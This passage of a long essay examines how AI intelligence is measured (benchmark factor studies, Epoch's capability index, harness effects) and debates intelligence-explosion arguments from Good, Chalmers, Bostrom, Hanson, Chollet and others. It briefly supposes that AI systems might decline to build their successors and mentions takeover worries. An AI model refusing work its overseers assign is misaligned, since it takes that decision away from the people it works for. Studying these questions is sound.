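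### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a company announces, "This model is more intelligent than the last." The two models have these success rates and permissions:

| Model | Writing code | Translating | Tax advice | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 90% | 65% | Send emails and make payments |
| New | 85% | 80% | 70% | Answer questions only |

With equal weights, the old model averages 65% and the new one 78%, which is presumably what the company means. A translation agency would still do better to keep the old model.

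In terms of generality, the sentence becomes "This model succeeds at a wider range of tasks than the last." It no longer suggests a hidden cause, and it separates range from level of skill. But whether it is true depends on what counts as success. If the pass mark is 60%, the new model passes three tasks and the old one two. If it is 85%, each passes one. The comparison also depends on what counts as one task, which brings back the weighting problem. Suppose both models translate from twenty languages, always at the rates in the table. If we count each language separately, the old model passes twenty tasks at the 85% mark and the new one still passes one.

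The capability version is longer: "This model solves 85% of these coding problems, where the last solved 40%, and gives slightly better tax advice, but it translates less well." It is the most informative of the three and the easiest to check, and it shows the decline in translation that the average hid. We don't have to weight the tasks as long as we keep the whole list. But few people will read a list of 500 results, and a company that shortens it to "more capable" has to weight the tasks again.

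In terms of power, the company's sentence is false, because the old model can spend money and the new one can't. Someone responsible for security needs to know this. But we can't learn from it how well either model works, and an administrator could reverse the ranking in a minute by changing the models' permissions. If one system can make payments and another can open a dam, we also have to decide how much each power matters before we can compare them.

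If the new model were better at all three tasks, as P was better than Q at both of their tasks, "more intelligent" would be harmless shorthand. Giving up the word removes the suggestion of a hidden cause and some of the associations with ranking people, but comparing unlike abilities remains difficult.

All three versions also lose a prediction that a customer might want. Someone who hears that a model is more intelligent expects it to do better at tasks it hasn't been tested on, such as drafting a will or planning a bus timetable. A list of results for code, translation and tax covers only those three tasks. The customer's expectation is reasonable only if a model that improves at some tasks usually improves at others.

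## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

A customer who expects a better model to be better at everything assumes that the abilities of AI systems are positively correlated, as Spearman found among schoolchildren. Researchers test this by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare models, as the tests. They nearly always find positive correlations, and the common factor usually explains more of the variance in scores than *g* does in people. But models differ from one another in ways that people do not, so these results may have a different explanation.

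### Factor studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, including versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, but three factors described them better than one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so analysing them in turn could yield a general factor, as it did with Thurstone's separate abilities. The analysis fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models.

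Two studies from 2024 found a stronger common factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They looked for separate broad abilities like those in Carroll's hierarchy but could not make them fit, according to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. They settled instead on a general factor plus a smaller one for reading, writing and knowledge. They described the general factor as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled learned knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of 77 models to a few components and used these to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks.

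Three more recent analyses date from 2026. Kearns compared 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as tracking shuffled objects and spotting liars. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks.

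| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors explain 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | First component explains about 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Average correlation of 0.64, with about five factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
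| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | First component explains 90% |

We can't compare these percentages directly, partly because principal components give higher figures than factors do. The figures also depend on the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its result as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, and recommends adding tests of more basic and distinct abilities.

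Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer says the later group, which has just four models, is too small to confirm the change. Models from a single period also differ less from one another than models from the whole series, which lowers correlations. When he added models one at a time to the whole series, the factor's share of the variance fell only from 95.5% to 93.3%.

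### One index from many benchmarks

If one factor explains most of the variance, it makes sense to report a single score. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it compares to an IQ test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The main difficulty is that developers stop using a benchmark once models get nearly everything right, so GPT-4 and a model from 2026 have few tests in common. Examiners solve a similar problem, when pupils sit different papers, by using pupils who sat both to work out which was harder.

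Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. For example, the programming benchmark WeirdML and Chollet's ARC puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores it has.

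This partly solves the problem of weights. Nobody has to decide that mathematics counts for 20%, because the fitted slopes and difficulties determine how much each benchmark affects the result. But a benchmark gets more influence for distinguishing well between models, whether or not it tests something important. Epoch AI still has to choose the benchmarks, and an index built mostly on programming tests would largely measure programming.

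The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixed it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has 125.8 points, and Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These figures come from different editions of the index, and Epoch AI revises old values as new results arrive.

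Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the steps comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. The objection is correct. We could relabel the scale so that a model's number doubles with every ten points, and adjust the formula to match. Then 130, 140 and 150 would become 1, 2 and 4, making the second gain twice as large as the first. The formula would still predict the same benchmark scores, so those scores can't show which labelling is right.

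Estimates of capability also depend on small technical choices, such as how to count a perfect score. Under the formula, only unlimited capability would give a score of 100%, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9%. Judged on the ARC puzzles alone, a system with a perfect score would then have a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If Epoch AI counted the score as 99%, the figure would be 22 points. Results on other benchmarks reduce this effect, but it is one reason the method's treatment of perfect scores has drawn criticism, for example in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). The newer method does give better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

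### Why models might improve at everything together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but intelligence realists will tend to expect the deep world and pluralists the contingent one.

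Abilities can correlate across AI models because the models were trained with different amounts of computing power. Suppose that spelling and geometry have nothing in common except that both improve with training compute, which accounts for 70% of the variance between models in each. Spelling and geometry scores will then correlate at 0.70 across all models, but not at all among models trained with equal compute. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability in a primary school because older children have bigger feet and read better. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. The largest model in the study by Burnell and colleagues had about 1,300 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest, whereas healthy adult brains seldom differ in size by more than a factor of two.

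Two of the 2026 studies tried to remove such effects. Kearns predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters, then correlated the leftover differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. Krakauer removed the effect of release date, which reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

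Kearns's conclusion that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, and size explained only 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to the computing power used in training, since a developer can train a small model on far more text than a large one. Controlling for the number of parameters therefore removes only part of the effect of scale.

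Even perfect control for scale would leave other explanations for why scores rise together. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a cleaner collection may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals, which Kearns did not remove, though Ilić and Gignac did. The 4,395 models therefore provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 people would. Developers can also train models for the benchmarks their customers look at, whereas children have usually not spent months preparing for each part of an intelligence test.

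A better study would compare models of the same age, trained with equal computing power on the same text by the same methods. Researchers could then give some of them extra training in one skill, such as programming, and test all of them on tasks they had not been trained for. If the extra programming training also improved map reading and tax advice, that would be evidence for the deep world. Repeating the experiment with other skills would show whether the benefit is general or specific to programming. As with the proposed experiments on *g*, researchers would learn more from this than from another factor analysis of existing scores.

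### What the common factor leaves out

Epoch AI's data contain hints of some separate abilities. In its analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, the first component captured only about half the variance, less than in most of the studies above. A second, much smaller component was of borderline statistical significance. Tasks such as operating a computer over many steps scored high on it, while understanding video and advanced mathematics scored low. A colleague of the analyst recognised this odd combination as typical of Claude. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

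Epoch AI treats this "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues had also found that models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). The weaker language modelling is not very surprising, because such training teaches a model to answer questions instead of continuing ordinary text.

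Krakauer's evidence for hidden specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he removed the common factor, seven of the ten correlations among his five benchmarks were negative. But the benchmarks count almost equally in that factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. If the remaining scores vary by the same amount on each test, their correlations must average −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

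Competition mathematics, however, still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks. Krakauer sees the first pair as a group of reasoning tests and the second as a separate group that tests carrying out procedures. The pairings could also reflect difficulty, since models mastered the easier tests before they made much progress on the harder ones.

The leading models of September 2026 also had uneven profiles. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Like P and R in the example of the three systems, each is better at something, so which one ranks higher depends on how the abilities are weighted. The gaps are only a few points, and both models are far ahead of GPT-4.

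Recent progress looks very different by another single measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely options. The measurement is taken after a model's initial training on text, before developers train it further to follow instructions or reason. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The ECI, by contrast, rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. Changes in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces may explain some of the discrepancy, but the main reason is probably that most of the progress in those years came from the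 later training, which this measure omits.

### Ten human abilities with equal weights

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They test ten equally weighted areas, based on the hierarchy of human abilities that Carroll helped to develop: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

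GPT-5's total score of 57% combines very uneven results. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, a gap that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. A system with the same gap but perfect scores in the other nine areas would get 90%, yet it would have to relearn an employer's habits every morning. If storing memories counted for half of the total and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop to 32%.

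Equal weights are easy to understand, but no theory supports them. Psychologists developed the list of areas by studying differences between people, so it may miss abilities that nearly all adults share and that machines lack. The separate scores are still valuable because they revealed a weakness that a single total, or an index of ordinary benchmarks, could easily hide.

In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems get better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. The results suggested that they struggle to learn from experience in this way. People usually improve after playing a new board game several times, regardless of how they score on written tests.

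### Scoring a model apart from its equipment

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while leading models scored at most 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

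A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes game events to the model, carries out the model's moves and manages the record of the game so far. The foundation's standard harness works the same way for models from all companies, and the foundation uses its result, 62.7%, for comparisons. The other harness lets the model use features that OpenAI designed for managing its context, the text a model has available when it chooses its next move. Both results date from the same day, so the 37-point difference does not reflect progress in the model.

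People's scores also depend on their equipment. Someone who can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper may be unable to do it mentally, but we would not say that the paper made them more intelligent. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same harness, though even a shared harness may suit one company's models better than another's. Anyone deciding whether to use a model for a job should test it with the harness it will have at work.

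The choice also affects what counts as an ability. If managing a long record is an ability of the model, Astra lacked it and its maker's software supplied it. But if that task belongs to the surrounding software, the 62.7% score partly measures the limits of the standard harness. The 99.9% score shows that Astra and its maker's software can solve the games together, but neither score measures the intelligence of the model alone.

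### Testing an unfamiliar kind of mind

Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, much like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's strange intelligence. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't explain how they reached an answer. As a caution, she cites a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s.

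Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who answered questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans nearly always failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of his sight. Hans had been watching for tiny movements that people made without realising it when he reached the right number of taps.

Hans also appeared to spell, use a calendar and recognise musical notes. If a psychologist had tested him with different questioners, his scores in all these subjects would have risen and fallen together. A factor analysis would have produced a strong general factor because every score depended on whether he could see someone who knew the answer.

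Pfungst changed the possible cue while keeping the problem the same. Researchers can do this with a language model by rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem. Kearns notes several studies in which such changes altered scores drastically, though they should have made no difference. If similarity to the training examples helps a model on many benchmarks, scores on those benchmarks will correlate even if they are supposed to test different abilities. Researchers can detect this with experiments like Pfungst's, but not by adding more benchmarks of the same kind.

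### Predicting a task that nobody has tested

The practical value of a single number depends on how well it predicts performance on a new task. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks for which enough models had scores in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means the model that scores higher on one benchmark will also score higher on a benchmark from a different category about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

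This estimate is too optimistic for choosing between current models. Epoch AI warns that few models have scores on both benchmarks in each pair, and that correlations are higher when the models span many years. A model from 2025 will outperform one from 2019 on almost anything. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, but these are somewhat too high because each benchmark contributed to the index.

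Several ability scores can predict an AI system's performance better than one. Ruan and colleagues predicted performance on harder tasks best when they used three components, which also worked better than computing power or model size. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other tasks, studied how those abilities related to the lowest 80% of scores, and used that relationship to predict the top 20%. A method that allowed for both model size and several separate abilities predicted these scores more accurately than one based on principal components. However, both studies predicted results on benchmarks, which are more like one another than like most jobs.

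A general score is least reliable for tasks that differ from the benchmarks behind it. The 0.5% score on ARC-AGI-3 came from models that did very well on mathematics and programming tests. The index can also underrate specialised models, which may be excellent in their own field. It can overrate models whose developers trained them for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that this happens more with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

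A customer who replaces GPT-4 with a model that scores 40 points higher on the index can reasonably expect the new model to be better at drafting wills and planning bus timetables, even if nobody has tested those tasks. Astra and Fable 5.1 are only two points apart, so a customer choosing between them would learn more from trying both on last month's timetable, with the software the models will use at work, than from comparing their scores.

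## Whether intelligence can be magnified

Engineers have so far used a great deal of human work and money to make each AI model better than the last. Some people expect machines to take over this work and do it better each round because the previous round made them more intelligent. This is the argument for an intelligence explosion. It treats intelligence as an amount that can multiply, so it depends heavily on what kind of quantity intelligence is.

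### From one machine to the next

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

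Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If so, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if no war, ban, lack of interest or similar obstacle stops capable systems from using their abilities.

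Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce human-level AI much faster. To get beyond human level, he relies on "extendible methods", which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve it to get geniuses. Programming and learning algorithms are extendible, because engineers nearly always find ways to improve them.

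The step to superintelligence uses Good's reasoning and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design will be at least 10% more intelligent than the best one its designer can design. Chalmers considers the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument.

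He does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, but Bostrom does. *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thinks that any of the three could eventually invent the other two.

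We can measure speed and numbers, so "ten times faster" and "ten times as many" have clear meanings. Quality has no such unit, and it is hard to say how much extra speed or how many extra thinkers would make up for a lack of it. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who had expert advisers and voted on each move over the internet. Kasparov won, though he found it one of his hardest games.

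### How much each generation adds

Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1 on some scale, and each machine designs the next. Chalmers raises the possibility that a gain of 10% is followed by gains of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with a steady gain of 10%, and with gains that shrink more slowly, to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the original 10%.

| Generation | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … |
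|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

With steady gains, the tenth machine is 2.59 times as intelligent as the original. If the gains halve with each generation, intelligence levels off near 1.21 times the original. In the last column, intelligence has no ceiling, but it takes more than 8,000 generations to reach 2.59. Diminishing returns can therefore impose a firm limit or just make progress very slow.

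Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thinks the gains could also grow. He suggests that the difference between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The comparison is not very convincing, because it picks out a famous success and gives little indication of how much better the next designer will be.

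Faster machines would shorten the time between generations. If computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months. Infinitely many generations would fit into four years, although Chalmers says physical limits would stop this long before then. Greater speed can't raise the halving series above 1.21, but he notes that a small gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed could together have some of the effects of an explosion.

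Bostrom expresses the same dependence on returns as a fraction. The rate at which intelligence grows is the design effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", his word for how strongly the system resists improvement. If a machine does all its own design work, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, then its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) likewise takes as its main question the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a thinker you get by putting thought into making one.

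### Relabelling an explosion

All these figures depend on the choice of scale. If we replace each number in the steady series with its logarithm to base 10, then 1, 1.1, 1.21 and 1.331 become 0, 0.041, 0.083 and 0.124, and the tenth machine scores 0.414. The machines and their order are the same, but the scores now rise in equal steps of about 0.041 instead of exploding.

We can also turn a plateau into an explosion. The halving series starts 1, 1.1, 1.155, 1.184. If we relabel these machines 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on, we get the steady series. We therefore can't tell from a ranking which kind of growth is happening.

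Chalmers accepts that a logarithmic scale would almost certainly defeat his argument, and asks for a scale that fits our intuitions about intelligence. But intuition is of little help beyond the human range. Few people have any intuition about whether the gap between two machines far more able than us is larger than the gap between Einstein and a mouse.

Relabelling the scale can't change which systems overtake which others, or when. If some person ranks above every machine in the halving series, they will do so on any scale. We can also make forecasts without an intelligence scale, such as that within a year of matching the best AI researchers, machines will solve in a day problems that take a thousand experts ten years. Anyone could check that forecast with a calendar, and if it came true, it would justify most of people's hopes and fears about an intelligence explosion.

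Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode?*, asks what an explosion of intelligence would mean, a question he thinks Chalmers did not address. The measure of intelligence he devised with Legg has an upper limit, the score of AIXI. That limit doesn't settle much in practice, because machines could surpass people enormously and still score far below it.

### Intelligence as general betterness

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects machines to eventually become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, but he doubts that intelligence is a single thing that can be magnified. He argues that when we call a person, company or machine intelligent, we mainly mean that it has many useful mental abilities, so intelligence is more or less general mental "betterness". Hardly anyone worries that someone will discover a theory of betterness, use it to become better at everything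 and take over the world, and Hanson thinks we have about as little reason to worry about a grand theory of intelligence.

He describes both brains and software as large collections of modules, most of which improve one at a time. A person in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a single object that a blacksmith could forge and wield. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

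Language models are hard for Hanson to explain, because larger training runs improved translation, programming and general knowledge together. He allows that removing a restriction can improve many abilities at once, as when a drugged person sobers up. A shortage of computing power may have been such a restriction. His main objection is that one small project could not plausibly outgrow the rest of the world within weeks, but this doesn't rule out a worldwide acceleration over several years.

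*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange of blog posts that began in 2008. Hanson describes an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of users, as well as a few big ones.

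Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak, since what his team produced only slightly increased their ability to produce more. A better mouse makes an engineer a little quicker but no better at thinking of the next invention. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to invent. This difference is real, but it doesn't tell us how large the improvement would be, and the columns in the table differ on that point.

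### More than one variable

In *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional, potentially infinite quantity and writes equations for its growth. Davis also questioned whether more intelligence brings correspondingly more power. Bostrom had observed that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people enormous power compared with other apes, but Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He raised the possibility that a superintelligence would compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a person does to a mouse. An elephant's brain weighs thousands of times as much as a mouse's, but elephants do not control mice.

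*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the full range of human mental abilities, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. A machine with the full range would be good at building AI, since that is one of the abilities. But the post argues that exponential growth makes sense only for the single quantity, because otherwise there is no variable to put into the equation, and that a machine with a lot of that quantity might pass IQ tests and still be useless at building AI. A commenter replied that several variables could improve at once.

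The commenter is right about the mathematics. Suppose a machine has two abilities, programming and judging which experiments to run, and each generation raises each ability by a tenth of the other's current level. Starting from 1.5 and 0.5, the abilities reach 2.77 and 2.42 after ten generations, and both eventually grow by about 10% per generation. This growth involves no single quantity, and we can see that both abilities are growing without weighting them.

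However, the two abilities have to improve each other. If nobody finds a way to improve judgement and it stays at 0.5, programming gains only 0.05 per generation and rises in a straight line from 1.5 to 2.0. The objection to a single variable therefore leads to a more practical objection, that the ability that improves most slowly may hold back the rest.

### Minds that depend on their surroundings

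Chollet, who defines intelligence in terms of efficient learning, rejected the idea in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long, and children who grow up without human company do not develop ordinary human abilities. Very high IQs also don't reliably lead to great achievements, which he took as evidence that circumstances limit people more than their brains do.

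Chollet added that no individual has designed a mind better than their own. Billions of people have contributed to AI over many generations, and civilisation already improves itself by using its inventions to make more inventions. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and their tools had grown exponentially.

Part of this argument has dated. Language models learn from a large share of recorded culture, so a lack of culture is less of an obstacle for them than for a mind that had to start alone. Developers can also run many copies of one model, which gives it something like a population. But testing a medicine designed by an AI still means waiting to see whether patients recover, so Chollet's point about the environment is more persuasive for some fields than for others. His claim that science progresses linearly also requires a way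 to measure scientific progress, which is at least as hard to find as a measure of intelligence.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest case for diminishing returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he assumes that a singularity hypothesis must name a quantity and claim that its growth will accelerate and cause a discontinuity in human history. The quantity he examines is the general intelligence of artificial agents. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that a single bottleneck can slow a process even when all its other parts are improving.

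The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2020 they reported that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving exponentially only because the research effort grew too.

Whether a feedback loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose an AI company doubles the efficiency of its software in twelve months and can then run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research, the doubled workforce finishes it in nine months, and later doublings come even sooner. If the next doubling takes three times as much research, it takes eighteen months and the loop slows down.

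On this test, Moore's law is less discouraging than it sounds. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before, far less than twice as much. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated. But people are still needed to design chips, and twice as many researchers seldom get twice as much done when they share the same laboratories. Ideas may also run out faster in AI than in chip-making. Thorstad is right that nobody should assume proportionate returns, but the evidence does not show that an explosion is impossible.

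### People and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer critics such as Davis in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it isn't, and they accept that more computing power won't always produce smarter AI, that greater intelligence won't always bring greater power, and that progress can stall. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people still vastly outperform chimpanzees. Machines, they argue, could likewise have complicated limits and still vastly outperform us.

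This reply answers anyone who thinks that superintelligence requires a scale, since a system that beats people at everything ranks above them on any weighting of abilities. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse requires more than a ranking, because it compares the sizes of two gaps.

How people got so far ahead is less helpful to the argument. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time nobody came close to reaching the moon. Brains changed little in the last few thousand years, while people accumulated writing, mathematics and metallurgy. In a forest, a person raised without any of this would not seem much more capable than a chimpanzee. The gap between the species therefore reflects both what one brain can do and people's ability to build on what others have learned. Machines may be even better placed to do this, since a developer can copy what one model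 has learned into a million others.

The example also shows only that large gaps can exist. It doesn't show that a machine slightly more able than people would quickly open one, because nobody, including chimpanzees, designed people.

### Skill at AI research alone

Chalmers restates his argument without the word "intelligence". He needs an ability G, perhaps programming, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more. He also needs an ability H that we care about, such as scientific reasoning, and that reaches any given level once G is high enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will explode and H will rise with it, unless something prevents it.

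Suppose our programming ability is 100 and we can build a system whose ability is 110. If the proportionality holds, that system can build one with at least 121. This version doesn't require general intelligence, but Chalmers still needs a scale of programming ability that supports ratios. Only the connection with H avoids the need for such a scale, because it depends on thresholds. Enough programming ability eventually produces a system that can, say, find a cure for a disease.

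H doesn't have to be an ability the programmer has, either. Chalmers notes that a talent for design is unlikely to go with being happy, but may go with being able to create happy systems. The engineers who built AlphaGo did so without being able to beat the best Go players themselves. A machine that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at medicine could in principle build another that was excellent at medicine.

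This makes it much harder to dismiss the argument by showing that human abilities are separate. However, the argument now depends on what AI research involves. Writing and testing code is easy to check, so it is fairly easy to train a machine to do it. Choosing a worthwhile research problem is harder to check, and so is deciding whether a surprising result is an error. If AI research needs the judgement about ends that Aristotle called practical wisdom, a machine that lacks it will need people to supply it, and the pace of the loop will depend on them.

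A good designer also needs a way to recognise success. A Go program can play itself millions of times and count its wins. Being a good grandparent has no comparable test, so explosive growth in programming ability might improve such abilities last, or improve only the imitation of them.

Chalmers expects motives to be the most likely obstacle. People may decide not to build more capable systems, or the systems may decline to build successors.

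### Altman's logarithm

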